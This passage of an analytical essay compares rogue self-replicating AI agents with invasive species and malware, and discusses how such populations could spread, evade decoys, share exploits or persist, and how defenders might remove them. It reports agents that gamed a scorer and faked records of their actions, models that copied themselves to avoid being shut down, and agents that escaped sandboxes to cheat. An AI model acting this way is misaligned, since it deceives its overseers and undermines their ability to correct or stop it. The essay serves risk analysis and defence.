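Defenders can disable a botnet that depends on its owners' instructions by cutting it off from them, but AI agents that plan for themselves would keep working after being cut off. The Toronto-led worm had a similar weak point in the few machines that ran its model. If every device ran its own model, defenders would have to clean up the devices one at a time, an approach that failed with Conficker.

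Defenders would also have to work quickly. If a population on household devices doubled every three days, in line with Zhou and Freeman's estimate, they would need to remove more than a fifth of all the agents every day to stop it growing. If they cleaned up once a week, they would need to remove more than 80% each time, and if they did so every ten days, more than 90%. Growth would slow as vulnerable machines ran out, but by then the population would be large.

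The condition that no new members arrive is even harder to meet. Like a seed in the soil, a copy of an open-weight model on a disk does nothing until someone runs it, and no search could find every copy. Defenders who removed every running agent could still face a new population the next day. Removal would be more lasting if the agents ran on a model that only one company held, provided that the company secured its weights and no copies remained elsewhere.

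In 2024 METR judged that authorities would probably be unable to shut down a population of capable rogue agents once it was running on many hidden clusters of computers. This judgement is about a hypothetical population and hasn't been tested. The Conficker botnet gives it some support, because Conficker survived even though researchers could observe which machines were infected and its copies were far less able to hide than METR's imagined agents. But agents need more computing power than an ordinary worm, so they have fewer places to hide, and large clusters use noticeable amounts of electricity.

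Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, considered what governments could do if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. He examined three extreme measures: setting off electromagnetic pulses high in the atmosphere to disable electronics, shutting down the internet worldwide, and deploying specialised AI against the rogue one. Disabling electronics or the internet would cut off hospitals, payments and food deliveries, and computers that survived could start running agents again. Using one AI to hunt another could cause the kind of disruption that the Welchia worm did.

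Governments would also need to know what they were facing. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They found they had to establish who or what was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Identifying the source takes time, and a fast-growing population would spread in the meantime.

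All of this makes early detection more valuable. It is easiest inside AI companies, which own the computers and can switch them off. In May 2026 METR reported that agents at four companies could have started small rogue deployments, meaning sets of agents running inside the company without permission. A company that finds such a deployment early can remove it completely, as Washington did with its hornets. But the company has to be looking for it, as OpenAI's 68-day delay shows.

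Defenders could adapt baited traps to the open internet. Security researchers already run decoy computers that have no legitimate visitors, so anything that breaks into one is suspicious. Decoys built to attract AI agents, for example by appearing to have powerful graphics chips, could reveal a population while it was still small. They would work less well against agents that had learned to recognise them, and an empty decoy would be weak evidence that no agents were around. If a decoy had a 10% chance each month of attracting an existing population, it would still go six months without a visit 53% of the time.

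A response plan would need to specify who may act on an alarm. A cloud company can close an account within minutes, but nobody has clear authority over a television box in someone's home. Internet providers could cut off infected devices, though Asghari and colleagues suspected that some providers had not acted against the Conficker worm because it no longer seemed dangerous. A small group of AI agents that had not yet done any harm might look equally unimportant, even though it would be easiest to remove at that stage.

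## Where the comparison with AI fails

Rogue AI agents can plan and teach one another, which makes them more dangerous than the comparison with invasive species suggests. But they also run on machines that people control, share weaknesses with their copies, and may have no drive to multiply. Some critics say that nothing has gone rogue, and that the incidents of 2026 involved ordinary software with poor security.

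### A test for analogies

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid noted that, like the Earth, other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" that they had living creatures too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by Paul Bartha, uses this example to distinguish two kinds of relation. Horizontal relations are similarities between two cases, such as the Earth and Mars both having moons. Vertical relations hold within one case, such as any causal link between having a moon and supporting life.

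Reid's argument is weak because he listed similarities without showing that they made life possible on Earth. The pharmacologist Schaumann had a stronger analogy in 1934, when he tested meperidine, a new drug whose chemical structure resembled morphine's. It made mice curl their tails into an S, which he had seen only with morphine. He guessed that it would also relieve pain, and it did. Drugs with similar structures often act on the body in the same way, so the similarities he saw were plausibly connected to pain relief.

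*By Parallel Reasoning* (Bartha, 2009) proposes that a good argument from analogy must state a clear relationship that can be generalised. For invasions, that means identifying what caused the result in the animals and asking whether the same cause would operate among agents. The formula for founder numbers carries over to agents because it applies to anything whose members multiply and disappear independently, but the formula for the muskrats' advancing front does not, because it depends on animals having to cross the ground between one place and another, which agents don't have to do.

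Popular versions of the comparison often mention only the similarity. The headline of TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* adds that evolving AI "adapts to survive in ways we cannot predict". Many species adapt unpredictably without becoming invasive, so this is little reason to expect AI to behave like an invasive species.

An analogy can pass the test and still be imprecise. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. Nobody has shown that weeds and AI agents share equations in this way. Easwaran, who reviewed Bartha's book, notes that people typically use analogies in areas they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments, which fairly describes rogue AI. The comparison can show that a danger deserves investigation, but it can seldom provide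 a numerical estimate.

### Agents can plan and teach one another

Traps for spongy moths work because a male keeps following the scent, however many others the trap has already caught. A rogue AI agent could notice that other agents sent to a certain server never report back, and avoid that server. *Evolving AI* (2026) points out that people have never bred an animal more intelligent than themselves. Pest controllers therefore have no experience with an escaped population that might outwit them.

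The Hugging Face incident shows the extent of this ability. Wijk and colleagues found that within four hours, agents had developed a cheat that worked on all of the exercises. The agents then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate. In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had faked the record of something they did. The fakes the investigators saw were obvious tests, and agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But a population that can invent such tricks could use them against defenders if it had a reason to.

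Agents also learn as a group. Each quoll has to discover for itself that toads are poisonous, unless it can learn from its mother or a biologist. Suppose a thousand agents are looking for a way past a defence, and each has a 0.1% chance of finding one each day. An agent working alone would need about 1,000 days on average. If the agents share their results, there is a 63% chance that all of them will have the answer after the first day.

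The ability to plan helps defenders in one way, because a planner can decide against something. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack because they thought it was wrong, whereas rats don't spare nests for moral reasons. This offers only a little protection, since about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took part.

### Exact copies have the same weaknesses

A poison that kills 99% of 10,000 rats leaves 100 survivors, and if genes helped them survive, their young will be harder to kill. Exact copies of an AI model differ much less than rats do, so a single message might stop most of them. People clearing an island can't practice on its actual rats first, but if a model's weights are public, defenders can run it themselves and try thousands of messages before using one.

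Agents can share mistakes too. After reading the paper that described their test, OpenAI's agents wrongly expected the scorer to run a certain check, and many of them spent days working around it. A defender might waste a whole population's time in the same way by posting a false claim on a shared message board.

However, defenders' computers are also vulnerable because so many run the same software. In 2024 a faulty update from the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, according to an ABC News story on fears of an AI takeover of the internet. Uniformity makes both sides more fragile. It would favor defenders if rogue agents all ran one public model, and the agents if they used several models against millions of identical machines.

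### Agents need machines that people run

Guam's snakes live on animals that feed and breed without any help from people. Agents need electricity, chips and networks, and they depend on people for all three. They also need a lot of power. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, estimates that a human brain uses about 12 watts, while one H100 chip can draw 700, as much as 58 brains. Chips also wear out, so a population that could not replace them would shrink over the years even if nobody attacked it.

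This dependence on people's machines makes agents less dangerous than the comparison suggests, but only where people can find the machines and are willing to switch them off. House mice have lived on human food and in human buildings for thousands of years, and people have not got rid of them. People would likewise fail to get rid of agents on forgotten television boxes. An agent that occupies a large share of a data centre, however, can keep running only while somebody who could shut it down doesn't know about it or lets it run.

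### Copying may only be a means to an end

Every rat descends from rats that bred, so natural selection has made breeding central to what rats do. Language models have no such ancestry. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) gives "prevent yourself from being killed" as an example of the prompts that led 11 of Pan's 32 systems to copy themselves. Models in Pan's experiments also copied themselves to obtain more resources. Copying was a way to carry out an instruction, as it was for the Shanghai AI Laboratory agents that had to keep a service running.

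An agent might copy itself to finish a task and then have no further use for the copies. Suppose each agent that copies itself makes three copies. If 30% of those copies go on to copy themselves, each copying agent leaves an average of 0.9 successors that also copy, and the growth dies out. At 40%, the average is 1.2, and the population can keep growing. Ecologists rarely have to worry about this percentage because rats almost always inherit the urge to breed, but for agents it could easily be close to zero.

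Most agents that copied themselves would therefore probably not start an invasion. The exceptions are agents whose task never ends, such as making money, and agents instructed to spread. If a population contained both these agents and others, soon only the agents whose copies also copied themselves would still be increasing in number.

### Defenders can change the surroundings

The largest advantage that defenders of computers have over conservationists is probably that a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in a day, while nobody can quickly give Guam's birds a sense of danger. Many owners never install fixes, though, as the spread of the Conficker worm showed.

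Defenders can also use AI. In Import AI, Clark suggested that people may have to release their own agents onto the internet as "white blood cells" against hostile ones. Writers on the forum LessWrong have tested this analogy much as Bartha would. White blood cells work partly because the body recognises and feeds them. Defensive agents would not get that recognition or support by default, and they would put effort into useful work while their rivals put everything into spreading. They might also change in harmful ways, as white blood cells do in leukaemia.

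One proposed remedy is to give each defensive agent a digital signature that cloud companies can recognise, and to have the agent shut down when the signature expires. People could also fund the defenders and cut off money to their opponents. An immune system works because the body supports it, and these measures would give defensive agents the same kind of support. They seem more promising than releasing friendly agents and hoping they win.

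### Personality self-replicators

It is harder to say what counts as one AI agent than what counts as one rat, although the discussion so far has assumed that this is clear. An AI agent consists of a model's weights, a program that connects the model to tools, and instructions and memories, which can all be on different computers. In March 2026 the LessWrong writer eggsyntax argued in *personality self replicators* that an agent could multiply by copying only its instructions and memories.

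The example was OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents that had become very popular within weeks. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguished one OpenClaw agent from another. To reproduce, an agent could rent a server, download the public program, copy its files across and start the program. The new agent would send its requests over the internet to a commercial model, as the original did, so it wouldn't need a copy of the model's weights. The weights of a large model can fill a terabyte, while the agent's files, even with a long history attached, would upload in about a second over a slow home connection.

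This removes model size as a limit on spread, but the company that runs the model can refuse to serve the agents. Eggsyntax lists three other ways to stop them: hosting companies can close their servers, financial companies can cut off their money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in the program they run on. Agents could switch to another model, and hiding among a provider's customers might not be hard, since providers already process tens of trillions of tokens a day. Still, while only a few companies offered models good enough for the job, those companies could have stopped most of the population.

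| What reproduces | What it has to copy | Who could most easily stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Its weights, up to a terabyte or more | Whoever controls the hardware |
| An agent's personality and memory | About 50 kilobytes of text | The company whose model it uses |
| A persona | A prompt, sometimes with training data | The developer of a model that supports it |

The personas in the last row are characters that a model plays. In 2025 some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o became attached to "awakened" personas, which spread when users shared the prompts that produced them. According to *Persona self replication experiment*, OpenAI ended this by training its models against such personas, sending suspicious conversations to a different model and finally withdrawing GPT-4o from its chat service. This worked because OpenAI controlled the weights and no other developer hosted the personas.

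The April 2026 experiment tested whether one of these personas could move to another model. Researchers first trained a copy of GPT-4o to support it. With help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the persona then specified and produced 50 conversations for training an ordinary GPT-4o. When the original was shown pairs of answers, one its own and one from the new version, it identified its own 58% of the time, which is statistically no better than guessing. It was right 52% of the time when the other answer came from a version moved to Llama, an open-weight model from Meta.

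These results partly reflect the prompt shared by all the versions. Without it, the original recognised its own answer 98% of the time. When an untrained GPT-4o received the prompt, the original mistook that model's answers for its own in 78% of cases, so the test was not demanding. But the training did change the model's preferences. Even without the prompt, the new version preferred the awakened identity to six alternatives, which ordinary GPT-4o did not.

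### How the debate about personality self-replicators turned out

One commenter on eggsyntax's post expected such agents to have many offspring and give each one little, as weeds and mice do. Agents tend to lose control of their money, so a parent with enough for 500 million tokens would do better to start 100 copies with enough for 5 million each than to start one with all of it. If a scammer emptied one copy's account, the other 99 could carry on. The comparison passes Bartha's test well here, because high and unpredictable losses among the young are also a reason for animals to have many offspring.

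Reducing the number of replicators without eliminating them can still help. Suppressing Emotet for ten months did a lot of good even though it came back. The same commenter thought partial reduction would be the worst response, because the survivors would be the ones that could resist, but that claim is too strong.

Another commenter, who ran an OpenClaw agent, found it too passive to be a threat. It kept asking for permission, and the models it needed were expensive. The commenter expected this to change within six to nine months, once open-weight models matched the commercial models of March 2026. Eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from these agents in 2026 at under 20%. Since then, open-weight models have broken into machines and copied themselves in several tests, so the forecast about their abilities looks about right. But no one has confirmed a self-sustaining population of personality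 self-replicators.

Individuals can be hard to count even when the copying unit is clear. In the Toronto-led worm, infected machines too weak to run the model send their queries to stronger ones, as a diagram from the CleverHans Lab shows. Suppose 20 copies depend on one such stronger machine. If they were independent founders, with a birth rate 10% above the death rate, all 20 lines would die out about 15% of the time. But if losing the machine stops every copy, they are closer to a single founder, whose line dies out about 91% of the time. Botanists have a similar problem with Pando, a grove in Utah whose tens of thousands of aspen trunks share one root system.

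### Thousands of invasions and no confirmed rogue population

Ecologists can study more than 37,000 established introductions and compare species that spread with species that failed. AI has at most one comparable case, a swarm that a New York Times reporter interviewed in October, and it may not have been running beyond its owner's control. Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical that month, and no case has been confirmed since.

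The lack of established rogue AI populations is only mildly reassuring. The agents in the known incidents were mostly trying to pass a test or finish a task, and few if any were trying to survive on their own, so their failure to establish a population is almost no evidence about agents that would try. If 30 groups of agents had tried and failed, that would suggest success was fairly unlikely. With a 10% chance of success for each group, the probability of all 30 failing would be only 4%.

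Past invasions give no evidence about how capable the next AI models will be, so forecasts about rogue AI have to rest on judgement. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months, while other experts quoted by the Associated Press found the idea far-fetched.

### The case for calling it malware

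Many critics object to comparing a rogue AI to any animal, because the comparison treats software as a living thing. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits clickbait headlines and hides more important issues. In *“Swarms of Rogue Agents” Means MALWARE* (2026), Jim Stewartson, who has run software teams for decades, accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of making "the largest malware products ever built" and calling it intelligence. He describes the swarms as thousands of copies of one program using enormous computing power to brute-force a problem that people gave it.

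The Hugging Face incident gives this view considerable support. OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that the company had deliberately reduced the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. The sandboxes were insecure and the monitor was not running. Misra adds that the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to gain freedom.

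The critics also think that saying an AI "goes rogue" can make the company that built it look like a victim. If the same event were described as the company's malware breaking into somebody else's servers, they think people would ask who was negligent and who should pay. Stewartson says he would fire the engineering managers and shut down the product until it stopped committing crimes. Jeff Watkins told Live Science in May that he thought the more realistic danger was criminals using AI agents to speed up the attacks they already make.

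Much of this is right, especially about responsibility, but it explains less than it seems to. OpenAI had told each agent to work alone on its own exercise, so if training rewarded communication, it did so against the company's intentions. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. The company has an interest in how it describes its own failure, but the outside investigators also found agents doing things nobody had asked for.

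Poor security at one company is only part of the explanation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across all the major AI companies, and Anthropic has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Better sandboxes would have prevented some of these incidents but would not have removed the agents' tendency to look for a way out.

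An AI can also be out of control while following instructions. Bengio points out that a system given a goal has to work out its own subgoals, which people may not like. A reader of investigator Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, published in Planned Obsolescence, suggested that the agents were trying very hard to complete their task and hid information because doing so helped. If so, a repeat is more likely than if they had rebelled, since every useful agent tries hard to complete its task. Furze (2026) similarly argues in *Rogue AI* that people should worry precisely because none of the recent cases was a rogue AI.

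It also matters little whether the agents "really" wanted anything. On his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines a man at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that he recruits a horde, robs the bank and overthrows the mayor. Learning that he was only acting would do little to help the townspeople.

A program can be both malware and rogue. The Morris worm was a harmful program whose human author lost control of it within hours. The malware label is better for deciding who is responsible and what a company should have fixed. Comparisons with living things become useful only once an AI population keeps going without its makers, and nobody has confirmed that this has happened.

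### Epidemics, parasites and ordinary worms

Even then, an invasive species may not be the best model. Epidemiologists divide a population into people who can catch a disease, people who have it and people who are immune. Their model suits software fixes better than an ecological one does, because a fixed computer resembles an immune person. If each infected machine would infect four others before any fixes, the infection stops growing once 75% of machines are immune. The calculation assumes that immunity is complete, which is reasonable for a worm that can break in only one way. If AI agents can find another way into 40% of the fixed machines, each infected machine still infects 1.6 others after every owner has installed the fix, so the infection keeps spreading.

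Parasites are a better model for agents that use somebody else's computer or model. Like parasites, these agents benefit from doing little harm, because they lose their resources if the host dies. A personality self-replicator also depends on a provider that could cut it off. But most parasites can't switch to another kind of host when the first becomes hostile, while an agent may be able to switch models by changing one setting.

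Eggsyntax considers computer viruses a closer comparison than models that copy their own weights. Viruses and worms replicate easily and already live on the machines that agents would use, so their history is the most direct evidence of how quickly software can spread and how long neglected devices stay infected. It is a poor guide to agents that change their methods when a defence stops them. It also provides little evidence about whether small populations survive, because a single copy of an ordinary worm is usually enough to start an outbreak. Ecologists have studied the survival of small populations in thousands of species, which is the main reason to keep invasive species among the models.
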